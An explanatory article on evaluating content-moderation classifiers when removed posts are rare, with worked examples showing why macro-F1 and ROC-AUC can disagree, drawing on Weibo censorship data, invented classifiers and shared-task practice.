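# Evaluating content-moderation classifiers when few posts are removed: why macro-F1 and ROC-AUC can disagree

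## Removed posts, scores and thresholds: what the two measures measure

A content-moderation classifier is a program that estimates how likely a platform's moderators are to remove a post. Ze, Hu and Prodani (2025), in *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, tested six classifiers on posts from the Chinese microblog service Weibo. A fine-tuned BERT, a large neural network for text, had the highest ROC-AUC (0.941) but a lower macro-F1 (0.733) than a logistic regression on a single feature (0.744). Both are standard measures of how well a classifier works, and higher is better on both, so the two measures rank these two classifiers in opposite order.

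The two measures can disagree without any calculation error. ROC-AUC measures how well a classifier ranks posts by how likely they are to be removed. Macro-F1 measures the yes-or-no decisions that result from applying a threshold to that ranking. Removed posts usually make up a few per cent of the total or less, and with so few removals, a classifier can rank posts well and still make poor decisions.

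### Where removal data come from

To train or test a classifier of this kind, a researcher needs a collection of posts and a record of which ones the platform removed. The platform has that record, but outside researchers have to reconstruct it. Fu, Chan and Chau (2013) describe how they did this for Weibo in *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China*. Their system, Weiboscope, followed about 350,000 users with at least 1,000 followers each, saved their posts through the public API of Weibo's operator, Sina, and later checked the same timelines again. If a saved post was missing, the system queried that post again.

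Sina's servers returned one of two messages for such a query, "weibo does not exist" or "permission denied". Sina did not explain the difference, so the team tried the query on posts whose fate they already knew. They concluded that "permission denied" marked posts that censors had hidden from other users, while "weibo does not exist" covered both posts deleted by their authors and posts erased completely by censors. They could not tell these two apart, so they counted only "permission denied" as censorship. They describe the evidence for this interpretation of the messages as circumstantial.

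That choice of label greatly changes how rare removed posts appear to be. The University of Hong Kong's *Open Weiboscope Data Access*, the public release of the 2012 data, lists about 226.8 million messages, of which 10.9 million are deleted and 86,083 are "permission denied". Under the first label, roughly one post in twenty counts as removed; under the second, only about one in 2,600 does. The number of posts in this sample that censors took down presumably lies between the two counts. The share of all posts that belong to the removed class is called prevalence, and it depends on the dataset as much as on the platform. To find keywords associated with censorship, Fu and colleagues paired each of 17,594 censored posts with two uncensored posts by the same author where possible, which gave them a corpus with a prevalence of one third.

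A post must also stay up long enough for someone to copy it. Sina limited the number of queries per hour, so Weiboscope checked fewer than ten accounts every three minutes, about 5,000 every six hours and about 38,000 once a day. One well-known scholar whose account was checked daily posted a comment on the activist Chen Guangcheng at 18:46 on 2 May 2012. Weiboscope saved it at 19:41, and a sudden drop in reposts suggests that censors hid it between 20:07 and 20:16. Saving it was lucky, because one visit a day at a random hour has about a one in sixteen chance of catching a post that stays up for ninety minutes.

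### From text to score, and from score to decision

Wherever the labels come from, the researcher sets some of the labelled posts aside as a test set and trains a classifier on the rest. The classifier learns patterns that separate removed posts from kept ones. It then gives any new post a score, here between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning the post is more likely to be a removed one.

Logistic regression on word features is the simpler of the two methods in the Weibo comparison. It describes a post by a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as how often certain words occur in it, multiplies each number by a weight that it has learned from the labelled examples, and adds everything up together with a constant $b$. It then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

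$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example of this for a film review with six features, including how many of its words appear on a list of positive words and how many on a list of negative words. The weighted sum is 0.833, which gives the review a score of 0.70 for being favourable.

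A transformer is a neural network that represents each word by a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "loan". BERT, a widely used transformer, first learns by guessing hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adds a small classifier on top of this pretrained network and trains it on the labelled posts, often adjusting the network slightly as well. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Masked Language Models* that this classifier may well be a logistic regression. The two methods can therefore share their last step and differ only in its inputs, which are word features chosen by a person in one case and a learned summary of the whole text in the other.

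To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a post. The usual default is 0.5. Jurafsky and Martin use it in their decision rule, which assigns the positive class when the estimated probability is greater than 0.5, but the method doesn't require that value. A lower threshold catches more of the removed posts but also flags more posts that moderators left up.

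### The confusion matrix, and the trouble with accuracy

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 posts, of which moderators removed 300, and suppose that a classifier with some fixed threshold flags 360 of them. Comparing the flags with what the moderators did gives a table with four cells, the confusion matrix:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 360 |
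| Not flagged | 120 (false negatives) | 9,520 (true negatives) | 9,640 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Here, "positive" means removed by moderators. A false positive is a post that the classifier flagged but moderators left up, and a false negative is a removed post that the classifier missed.

Accuracy is the share of posts on which the classifier and the moderators agree. In the table it is $(180 + 9{,}520)/10{,}000$, or 97 per cent. A program that flags nothing is also 97 per cent accurate, because it is right on the 9,700 posts that the moderators did not remove. Accuracy therefore does not distinguish a classifier that finds 180 of the 300 removed posts from a program that finds none.

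The two tie on accuracy because exactly half of the classifier's flags are correct. Compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag adds one right answer and each wrong flag takes one away, so a classifier beats the program that flags nothing only if more than half of its flags are correct. Many useful classifiers fail that condition. A classifier that lets moderators find 250 of the 300 offending posts by checking 1,000 flagged ones would probably help them, yet its accuracy is only 92 per cent. This is the accuracy paradox, and it gets worse as the class of interest gets rarer. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a company looking for the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A program that always answers "not about pie" is 99.99 per cent accurate but useless to the company, since it finds none of them.

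### Precision, recall and F1

The usual remedy is to leave the 9,520 true negatives out of it and look at the removed class by itself. Precision is the share of flagged posts that were in fact removed, and recall is the share of removed posts that the classifier flagged:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{180}{180+180} = 0.50, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{180}{180+120} = 0.60$$

Either one is easy to push up at the other's expense. Flag everything and recall is perfect, while precision sinks to 0.03, the prevalence. Flag only the single most blatant post and precision is probably perfect, while recall is next to nothing. F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean:

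$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ stand for the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For the table above this comes to $360/660$, or 0.545. The reason for a harmonic mean, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, is that it stays closer to the smaller of the two numbers than an ordinary average does. The program that flags everything shows why that is desirable: the ordinary average of its precision and recall is a respectable-looking 0.515, and its F1 is 0.058.

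The kept class also has an F1, which counts the 9,520 posts the classifier correctly left alone as the successes. The classifier did not flag 9,640 posts, and 9,520 of them were kept, so its precision on this class is 0.988. It left 9,520 of the 9,700 kept posts alone, so its recall is 0.981. The F1 of the kept class is therefore 0.984.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these two values. (Some researchers use the same name for a second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them.) The two programs now look like this:

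| | F1, removed class | F1, kept class | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier above | 0.545 | 0.984 | 0.765 | 0.97 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0.985 | 0.492 | 0.97 |

Macro-F1 distinguishes the two where accuracy could not, because each class counts for half of the average however few posts it contains. Pooling the counts of both classes before calculating F1, which Jurafsky and Martin call microaveraging, would remove this equal weighting. With two classes and one label per post, the pooled F1 equals accuracy.

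The values in the kept-class column are nearly the same. With so many kept posts, almost any classifier that doesn't wrongly flag many of them will get an F1 of about 0.98 on that class, and the program that flags nothing scores slightly higher than the rest. At low prevalence, the difference in macro-F1 between two sensible classifiers is therefore roughly half the difference in their removed-class F1. The program that flags nothing gets a macro-F1 of about 0.49 here, so 0.75 is less impressive than it may sound to someone used to school marks.

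### The ROC curve and the area under it

The results so far come from one confusion matrix, computed at one threshold, and changing the threshold would change all four cells. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate (recall) against the false positive rate, the share of kept posts that the classifier flags, at every possible threshold. The matrix above gives one point on the curve, with a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of $180/9{,}700$, or about 0.019.

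Ten posts are enough to draw a whole ROC curve by hand. In this example, moderators removed four posts and kept six, a far higher prevalence than on any real platform. The table lists the posts from highest score to lowest. Each row gives the rates when the threshold is set at that post's score, so that the classifier flags that post and all those above it.

| Score | What moderators did | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
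|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | removed | 1/4 | 0 | 1/1 |
| 0.90 | removed | 2/4 | 0 | 2/2 |
| 0.80 | kept | 2/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 0.70 | removed | 3/4 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.60 | kept | 3/4 | 2/6 | 3/5 |
| 0.55 | kept | 3/4 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 0.40 | removed | 4/4 | 3/6 | 4/7 |
| 0.30 | kept | 4/4 | 4/6 | 4/8 |
| 0.20 | kept | 4/4 | 5/6 | 4/9 |
| 0.10 | kept | 4/4 | 6/6 | 4/10 |

The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold moves down the list, each removed post moves the curve up by a quarter and each kept post moves it right by a sixth, until everything is flagged and the curve reaches the top right corner. A perfect classifier would put all four removed posts first, so its curve would go straight up and then straight across. A classifier that scored posts at random would roughly follow the diagonal.

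ROC-AUC is the area under this staircase. Each step to the right adds a column one sixth wide, as high as the curve stands at that moment. The six kept posts, in order, add columns of height 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1, 1 and 1, which gives

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{2}{4}+\frac{3}{4}+\frac{3}{4}+1+1+1\right) = \frac{20}{24} \approx 0.83$$

We can get the same number without a curve by counting pairs of posts. Four removed posts and six kept ones make 24 pairs with one post of each kind. A pair is correctly ordered if the removed post has the higher score. The removed posts at 0.95 and 0.90 outscore all six kept posts, the one at 0.70 outscores five, and the one at 0.40 outscores three, so $6+6+5+3 = 20$ of the 24 pairs are correctly ordered.

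The two must agree because the square can be divided into 24 cells, each a sixth wide and a quarter high, with one cell for each pair of a removed and a kept post. In the column above a kept post, the number of cells under the curve equals the number of removed posts the curve has already passed, which are the ones that score higher than that kept post. So each cell under the curve represents one correctly ordered pair. (If a removed and a kept post have the same score, the curve cuts diagonally through their cell and the pair counts as half.) ROC-AUC is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen removed post scores above a randomly chosen kept post. Guessing gives 0.5. In the larger example of 300 removed and 9,700 kept posts, an ROC-AUC of 0.94 would mean that about 2.74 million of the 2.91 million pairs are in the right order.

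That count doesn't use a threshold, but macro-F1 requires one. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the top six of the ten posts, three of them wrongly, and misses one removed post. F1 is 0.6 for each class, so macro-F1 is also 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags the top four, one of them wrongly, and again misses one removed post, but macro-F1 rises to 0.79. ROC-AUC is the same in both cases because the ten scores are the same.

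A second curve, the precision-recall curve, uses the last column of the table. It plots precision against recall over all thresholds. In this example, it shows that catching all four removed posts requires accepting three wrong flags out of seven.

Neither curve shows whether scores are calibrated, meaning that they can be read as probabilities. If scores are calibrated, a fifth of the posts with a score of 0.2 were removed. Halving all ten scores in the table would undo any calibration they had but keep the posts in the same order, so both curves and the ROC-AUC of 0.83 would stay the same. The highest score would then be 0.475, so a classifier with the customary threshold of 0.5 would flag none of the ten posts, and its macro-F1 would drop from 0.6 to 0.375.

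## How macro-F1 and ROC-AUC come to rank classifiers differently

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while macro-F1 also depends on the threshold and on prevalence. The two metrics can rank a pair of classifiers differently for three reasons. The classifier with the higher ROC-AUC may have a badly placed threshold. A classifier may rank posts well mainly in a part of the list far from any sensible threshold. The classifiers may also have been tested on sets with different shares of removed posts.

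Two invented classifiers, S and K, are enough to show all three. Both score 10,000 posts, of which moderators removed 300. We keep these numbers until we vary prevalence.

### One ranking, several thresholds

Suppose classifier S's scores for kept posts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for removed posts follow a normal distribution with mean 2.2 and the same standard deviation. The logistic function would map these scores to values between 0 and 1 without changing their order.

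ROC-AUC is the chance that a random removed post outscores a random kept one. The difference between two such scores is again normally distributed, with mean 2.2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.556) \approx 0.94$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, gives the general formula for two normal distributions with any means and spreads.

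Here is what happens to the same 10,000 scores at three different thresholds:

| Threshold | Posts flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1, removed | F1, kept | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,575 | 259 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 2.2 | 285 | 150 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 2.68 | 130 | 95 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

A researcher could easily end up with any of these three thresholds. The two bell curves are equally high at 1.1, so the default cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to that threshold if S was trained on equal numbers of removed and kept posts, or with class weights that have the same effect. When prevalence is 3 per cent, a post at 2.68 is as likely to be removed as kept, so the default corresponds to 2.68 if the scores are calibrated. At 2.2, the macro-F1 of S equals its maximum to two decimals.

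The value at 1.1 is low because S flags so many posts. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that the denominator of F1 is the number of flagged posts plus the number of removed posts, so the F1 of the removed class at 1.1 is $518/1{,}875$. S finds 109 more removed posts there than at 2.2, but it flags 1,290 more posts. Macro-F1 tends to be high when a classifier flags roughly as many posts as moderators removed, and at 2.2 S flags 285 posts, close to the 300 removed.

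A bad threshold can give S a lower macro-F1 than a clearly worse classifier. Suppose a second classifier's scores for removed posts average 1.8 instead of 2.2, with everything else the same. Its ROC-AUC is 0.90, and it finds fewer removed posts than S at every false positive rate. With a threshold of 2.1, its macro-F1 is 0.69. Compared with S at a threshold of 1.1, the weaker classifier's macro-F1 is 0.09 higher, although its ROC-AUC is 0.04 lower. Even the smaller change in S's macro-F1 between thresholds of 2.2 and 2.68, about 0.035, is three times the macro-F1 gap between the two Weibo classifiers.

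Results at fixed thresholds are easy to misinterpret, as an experiment on a different rare class shows. *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (2026) looks for unusual events in networks that change over time, and reports F1 at thresholds of 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. On one dataset, a rival method, TCL, had an F1 of zero at all four thresholds, with no true positives and no false positives. These zeros show only that none of TCL's scores reached 0.01, although the paper takes them as a sign that TCL separates the classes poorly. A method that gave every anomaly a score of 0.009 and every normal event 0.001 would also have had an F1 of zero at all four thresholds, but a perfect ROC-AUC.

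### Curves of different shape

A better threshold would have repaired the comparison between S and the weaker classifier. It cannot repair the next one.

Classifier K recognises some of the removed posts very well but cannot tell the rest from kept posts. A filter that matches new posts against texts already taken down might behave a little like this. K puts 45 per cent of the removed posts and 0.5 per cent of the kept posts in a top group, with all other posts below, and orders the posts within each group at random. Its ROC curve therefore runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.005, 0.45), and then straight to (1, 1).

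The area under two such line segments is the average of the true positive rate at the corner and the share of kept posts that the classifier leaves alone there:

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \frac{0.45 + 0.995}{2} \approx 0.72$$

K has a much lower ROC-AUC than S because it orders posts within the lower group no better than chance. In about 45 per cent of all pairs of one removed and one kept post, the removed post is in the top group and the kept post is in the lower group, and K orders these pairs correctly. In about another 55 per cent, both posts are in the lower group, and K orders half of these pairs correctly. The remaining pairs are too few to make much difference.

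K's best threshold is at the corner, where it flags the whole top group, about 184 posts, of which 135 are correct. Beyond the corner each further removed post costs more than 58 wrong flags. At their best thresholds, then, the two classifiers compare like this:

| | ROC-AUC | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1, removed | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.94 | 285 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
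| K | 0.72 | 184 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

K is far behind S on ROC-AUC but ahead on macro-F1, whatever threshold S uses. If S flagged 184 posts, as K does, about 118 of its flags would be correct, compared with 135 of K's.

The two ROC curves cross twice. S is slightly ahead at the top of the list, K overtakes it at a false positive rate of about 0.0034, and S regains the lead for good at about 0.0102. A moderator reading down from the top would find more removed posts in K's list if she stopped somewhere between post 125 and post 235, and more in S's list if she stopped anywhere else. K's lead covers only about 0.7 per cent of the width of the ROC plot, and ROC-AUC is the average height of the curve over the whole width, so the lead adds almost nothing to K's ROC-AUC. But with 9,700 kept posts, each percentage point of false positive rate adds 97 wrong flags, which is nearly a third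 of the number of removed posts. At this prevalence, any classifier's best macro-F1 is therefore likely to come from a threshold within the first few percentage points of false positive rate.

That doesn't make K the better classifier. If the platform wants to find 90 per cent of the offending posts, moderators would have to read about 2,000 of the 10,000 posts with S and about 8,200 with K. Nearly all of S's advantage lies in how it orders posts below the threshold, which has no effect on macro-F1.

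Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, construct a similar pair of rankings of 100 cases, half of them positive, that both have an ROC-AUC of 0.70. The first ranking places 20 positive cases at the top and orders the remaining 80 cases at random. The second places 20 negative cases at the bottom and orders the rest at random. The first is better for a user who selects fewer than 50 cases, and the second is better for one who selects more than 50. They conclude that, in most practical situations, choosing a ranking is the same as choosing a classifier for the cutoff that one will use.

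The contrast can be much larger when the positive class is rarer. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) shows two crossing ROC curves for 20 positive and 2,000 negative examples. The first classifier ranks over half of the positives very high and has an area under the ROC curve of 0.813, while the second has an area of 0.875. Their areas under the precision-recall curve, to which high precision at low recall contributes most, are 0.514 for the first and 0.038 for the second.

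Real data can produce something close to these constructed cases. In *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, Sumpter (2023) used 11,183 regions of digitised mammograms, of which 2.3 per cent contained microcalcifications, small calcium deposits. He trained a logistic regression and a gradient boosting classifier, which adds up many small decision trees, on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Both had an ROC-AUC of 0.92, but the best F1 at any threshold was 0.60 for logistic regression and 0.69 for gradient boosting. The test half held only 130 positives, so the tie on ROC-AUC is uncertain by about 0.04 either way. Even so, best F1 gives a fairly strong reason to prefer gradient boosting, whereas ROC-AUC gives no reason to prefer either classifier.

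How loosely does one confusion matrix constrain the area under the curve? Sameni derives the limits. If a curve passes through a point with true positive rate $v$ and false positive rate $u$, and we know only that the curve never falls, then

$$v(1-u) \;\le\; \text{ROC-AUC} \;\le\; v + (1-u) - v(1-u)$$

ROC-AUC is lowest when the curve stays at zero until $u$, jumps to $v$ and remains there until the very end. It is highest when the curve starts at $v$ and jumps to 1 at $u$. At K's corner, these limits are 0.45 and 0.997. A classifier that gets a macro-F1 of 0.77 in this way could therefore rank posts worse than guessing overall, or almost perfectly.

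### The same classifier at different prevalences

So far every comparison has used the same mixture of posts. To see what changes with the mixture, take $n$ posts with prevalence $\pi$. Moderators removed $\pi n$ of them, and the classifier flags a share TPR of those, which gives $\text{TPR}\cdot\pi n$ correct flags. Of the $(1-\pi)n$ kept posts it flags a share FPR. In the ratio of correct flags to all flags, $n$ cancels:

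$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

Putting this into the definition of F1 gives, for the removed class,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{1 + \text{TPR} + \text{FPR}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}$$

The last term in the denominator grows quickly as removed posts become rarer. When 3 per cent of posts are removed, there are 32 kept posts for each removed one, and at 0.7 per cent there are 142. The true-positive and false-positive rates need not change, so the ROC curve, which plots only those two rates, need not change either.

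Hold S at its threshold of 2.2, with a true positive rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.0139, and hold K at its corner. Their ROC-AUCs stay at 0.94 and 0.72 in every row:

| Prevalence | Precision, S | F1 removed, S | F1 kept, S | Macro-F1, S | Macro-F1, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 3% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
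| 0.7% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On a balanced test set, macro-F1 and ROC-AUC both rank S above K. At 3 per cent prevalence, macro-F1 ranks K higher while ROC-AUC still favours S, although the classifiers and their thresholds are the same. The macro-F1 ranking flips at a prevalence between 7 and 8 per cent, below which K's fewer false positives outweigh its lower recall.

S's macro-F1 first rises and then falls as removed posts get rarer. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which argues against using macro-F1 to evaluate language models that grade other models' answers, notes that each class's F1 depends on prevalence. In a balanced set, the removed posts that S misses make up a third of everything it leaves unflagged, which lowers the F1 of the kept class. As the share of kept posts grows, this effect shrinks, and the loss of precision on the removed class starts to pull macro-F1 down.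 So when two studies differ in prevalence, that difference alone isn't enough to tell which study's macro-F1 is inflated by it.

Prevalence varies more in the Weibo data than in the table. If S kept the same two rates, its removed-class F1 would be 0.65 on the keyword corpus, where one post in three was censored, and 0.03 at the rate of "permission denied" messages in the full collection, about one in 2,600.

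Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, mapped ROC-AUC and F1 over all combinations of true positive and true negative rates, once for balanced data and once with 5 per cent positives. The ROC-AUC map was the same in both cases, but the F1 map changed substantially. In their tests, random predictions had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.5 at every prevalence, while their F1 fell from about 0.5 on balanced data to below 0.1 with 5 per cent positives. An F1 of 0.3 is therefore worse than random guessing on balanced data but much better than guessing when 5 per cent of cases are positive.

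This assumes that the true and false positive rates stay the same when prevalence changes, which is disputed. Geoffrey Webb and Kai Ming Ting argued that this will rarely hold. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that it depends on whether the class causes the features or the features cause the class. In an epidemic, the infection causes the symptoms. More people fall ill, but new patients have the same symptoms as earlier ones, so a test for the illness keeps its true and false positive rates. In Webb and Ting's example, someone plays golf if the weather is pleasant and their diary is empty. If golf days become more common, the weather or the diary has changed, so the days without golf will look different too. Fawcett and Flach accept the criticism for cases like this one.

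Moderation looks more like the golf example, since a moderator reads the post and then decides. If a platform removes more posts because it has widened its rules, the extra posts will be of a new kind, and a classifier may well find fewer of them. Fawcett and Flach also warn about classes made up of several groups. If the removed class contains both spam and insults and only the spam increases, the true positive rate can change even though the spam and insults themselves are no different from before. The assumption is safest when the researcher changes the prevalence, for instance by discarding kept posts at random, because random selection doesn't change the mixture within each class.

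When the added posts are unlike the old ones, the effect can even be reversed, so that ROC-AUC changes more than macro-F1. If S is given another 10,000 kept posts, all so harmless that they score far below any removed post, prevalence halves to 1.5 per cent. None of the new posts is flagged at the threshold of 2.2, so the F1 of the removed class stays at 0.51 and macro-F1 hardly moves. But ROC-AUC rises from 0.94 to 0.97, because every removed post scores higher than every new one. Sumpter did this with simulated data, starting with 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives that were hard to tell from them, and adding 100, 1,000 and 10,000 easy negatives. ROC-AUC went from 0.68 to 0.85 to 0.96, although the difficult cases were still just as difficult.

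### What follows when the curves do not cross

Macro-F1 and ROC-AUC can disagree only within limits. If classifier A's ROC curve lies on or above classifier B's everywhere, then A dominates B, and A's best macro-F1 on the same test set is at least as high as B's.

To prove it, start from B's best threshold and call its false positive rate $u$ and its true positive rate $v$. A's curve also has a point at $u$, and its true positive rate there is at least $v$. So it is enough to show that macro-F1 cannot fall when $v$ rises and $u$ and $\pi$ stay fixed. Written in terms of the rates, the two halves of macro-F1 are

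$$F_1^{\text{removed}} = \frac{2\pi v}{\pi v + (1-\pi)u + \pi}$$

$$F_1^{\text{kept}} = \frac{2(1-\pi)(1-u)}{2(1-\pi)(1-u) + (1-\pi)u + \pi(1-v)}$$

In the first, $v$ appears above and below the line, but the rest of the denominator is a positive constant, so the fraction grows with $v$. In the second, a larger $v$ only makes the denominator smaller. Both values rise, and so does their average. A therefore does at least as well as B's best at this one threshold, and A's own best threshold can only improve on that. (Tied scores can leave a curve with points that no single threshold reaches, which matters mainly for classifiers that give only a few distinct scores.)

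Most of this argument also applies to other measures. Provost and Fawcett prove a general result for any measure that doesn't fall when the true positive rate rises and doesn't rise when the false positive rate does. Sumpter notes the same property for the best F1 of a single class. But these results only compare classifiers at their best thresholds. S dominates the weaker classifier from earlier but still lost to it with a threshold of 1.1.

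A dominating curve also has at least as much area under it, so if A dominates B, A can't score lower on either ROC-AUC or best macro-F1. If one classifier has the higher ROC-AUC and the other has the higher macro-F1 on the same test set, each at its best threshold, their ROC curves must therefore cross. Curves can also cross without affecting the order on either measure.

The ROC curves of different classifiers usually cross. Provost and Fawcett examined Andrew Bradley's published curves for six learning algorithms on six medical datasets and found no dataset on which one algorithm dominated the others. In their own experiments with Ron Kohavi on ten other datasets, they found only one where an algorithm dominated. *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms* (2018) also describes crossing curves as more common in practice than dominance.

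Switching to precision-recall curves doesn't avoid the problem, because one classifier dominates another on those curves exactly when it does on ROC curves, as Davis and Goadrich proved. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) calls dominance the only objective ranking of ROC curves and ranking by area subjective. That seems right for curves that cross, because someone has to decide which part of the curve matters. The area gives every false positive rate the same weight, whether or not anyone would run the classifier at that rate.

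### Checking a results table

A reader who finds such a reversal in a published table can often narrow down the cause without the data by checking whether the researchers tuned the thresholds. If they used 0.5 for every classifier, that choice alone may explain the reversal. *CLSGen* (2026), which fine-tunes language models to give probabilities along with explanations, reports F1 both at 0.5 and at the threshold that maximised F1 on separate development data. If two classifiers swap places between those two columns, the default threshold caused their order in the first. A threshold tuned on development data won't be exactly the best one for the test data, but F1 usually changes slowly near its maximum. Moving S's threshold from 2.2 to 2.1 or 2.3 lowers its macro-F1 by about 0.002. If the thresholds were tuned this way, a reversal much larger than that is unlikely to be due to imprecise tuning.

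If a paper prints the ROC curves, the far left of the plot is the place to check whether they cross. At a prevalence of 3 per cent, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.03 flags about as many kept posts as there are removed posts, and the region up to that rate is only a few millimetres wide on a plot of ordinary size. If the paper prints only numbers, a clear reversal in ranking between macro-F1 and ROC-AUC, with tuned thresholds and a single test set, is good evidence that the curves cross on those posts. If the test set contains few removed posts, another sample might produce curves that don't cross.

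Macro-F1 values should also all come from the same formula, because two are in use under that name. Opitz and Burst (2019) showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that the two can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. For example, with S at 1.1 and its weaker rival at 2.1, averaging the two classes' F1 values puts the rival ahead, 0.69 to 0.60. Averaging precision and recall over the classes first, and then taking their harmonic mean, puts S ahead, 0.694 to 0.686.

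Was prevalence the same? Within one table it usually is. For results from different papers, a reader can often recalculate, because precision, recall and prevalence together determine the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

Suppose a paper reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.50 on a balanced test set. The false positive rate is then about 0.015. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same on a platform where moderators remove 3 per cent of posts, precision would fall to 0.50.

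## The case for macro-F1 and other scores of actual decisions

A moderation system either takes a post down or leaves it up. A user whose post is deleted never sees the score behind the deletion, and if the system flags neither of two harmless posts, it doesn't matter which one the classifier ranked higher. The case for macro-F1 is that researchers should therefore judge a classifier by its decisions at the threshold where it will run. Classifier S ranks posts well throughout, but on this view, much of its 0.94 ROC-AUC reflects ranking that doesn't affect which posts are removed.

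The second half of the argument is for scoring decisions with macro-F1 rather than accuracy. At its threshold of 2.2, S classifies 10,000 posts, of which moderators removed 300. Finding one more removed post or making one fewer wrong flag would each raise accuracy by 0.0001. Macro-F1 would rise by 0.0013 for the extra removed post and by 0.0005 for the avoided wrong flag. Macro-F1 gives the two classes equal weight, so the 300 removed posts together count as much as the 9,700 kept ones.

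### What shared tasks use

Much of macro-F1's standing comes from shared tasks, competitions in which the organisers publish labelled data and score each team's predictions on test posts whose labels they withheld. OffensEval, a 2019 competition on offensive tweets, drew 115 teams. Its organisers, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, chose macro-F1 because the classes differed so much in size (*SemEval-2019 Task 6*, 2019). The best of the 104 systems in the main sub-task, a fine-tuned BERT, scored 0.829.

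Recent competitions have mostly kept macro-F1. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) ranked systems that detect polarising posts in 22 languages by average macro-F1. GermEval 2026, a German competition on tweets from a right-wing extremist network, also scored its four sub-tasks by macro-F1. The winning team, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, point out in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) that the rare harmful classes determine the score, even though the largest class holds 87 to 97 per cent of the tweets in each sub-task. However, a 2025 competition on hate speech in Bangla ranked teams by micro-F1, according to *SyntaxMind at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2026). Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every post has exactly one label.

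Wide use is weak evidence that a measure is right. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* surveyed 42 overview papers from five years of SemEval, the series that includes OffensEval. Macro-F1 was the most common measure. Fewer than a quarter of the papers gave a formula for the measure they used, and nearly three quarters gave either no reason for choosing it or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard".

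### Reading a reported macro-F1

Flagging nothing earned a macro-F1 of about 0.49 in the first example, and other programs with no skill hardly do better. Here are four of them on a test set where moderators removed 3.6 per cent of the posts:

| Program | F1, removed | F1, kept | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Flags a random 3.6% of posts | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
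| Flags each post on a coin toss | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Flags everything | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 |

Flagging nothing gives a macro-F1 of $(1-\pi)/(2-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is prevalence. In the OffensEval test set, 240 of 860 tweets were offensive, so the formula gives 0.42, the baseline that Zampieri and colleagues report. With two classes, a program that ignores the posts has an expected macro-F1 of at most 0.5, which it reaches only if it flags posts at the same rate as moderators remove them. At low prevalence, the usable range is therefore 0.5 to 1, and a classifier with a macro-F1 of 0.75 is about halfway along it.

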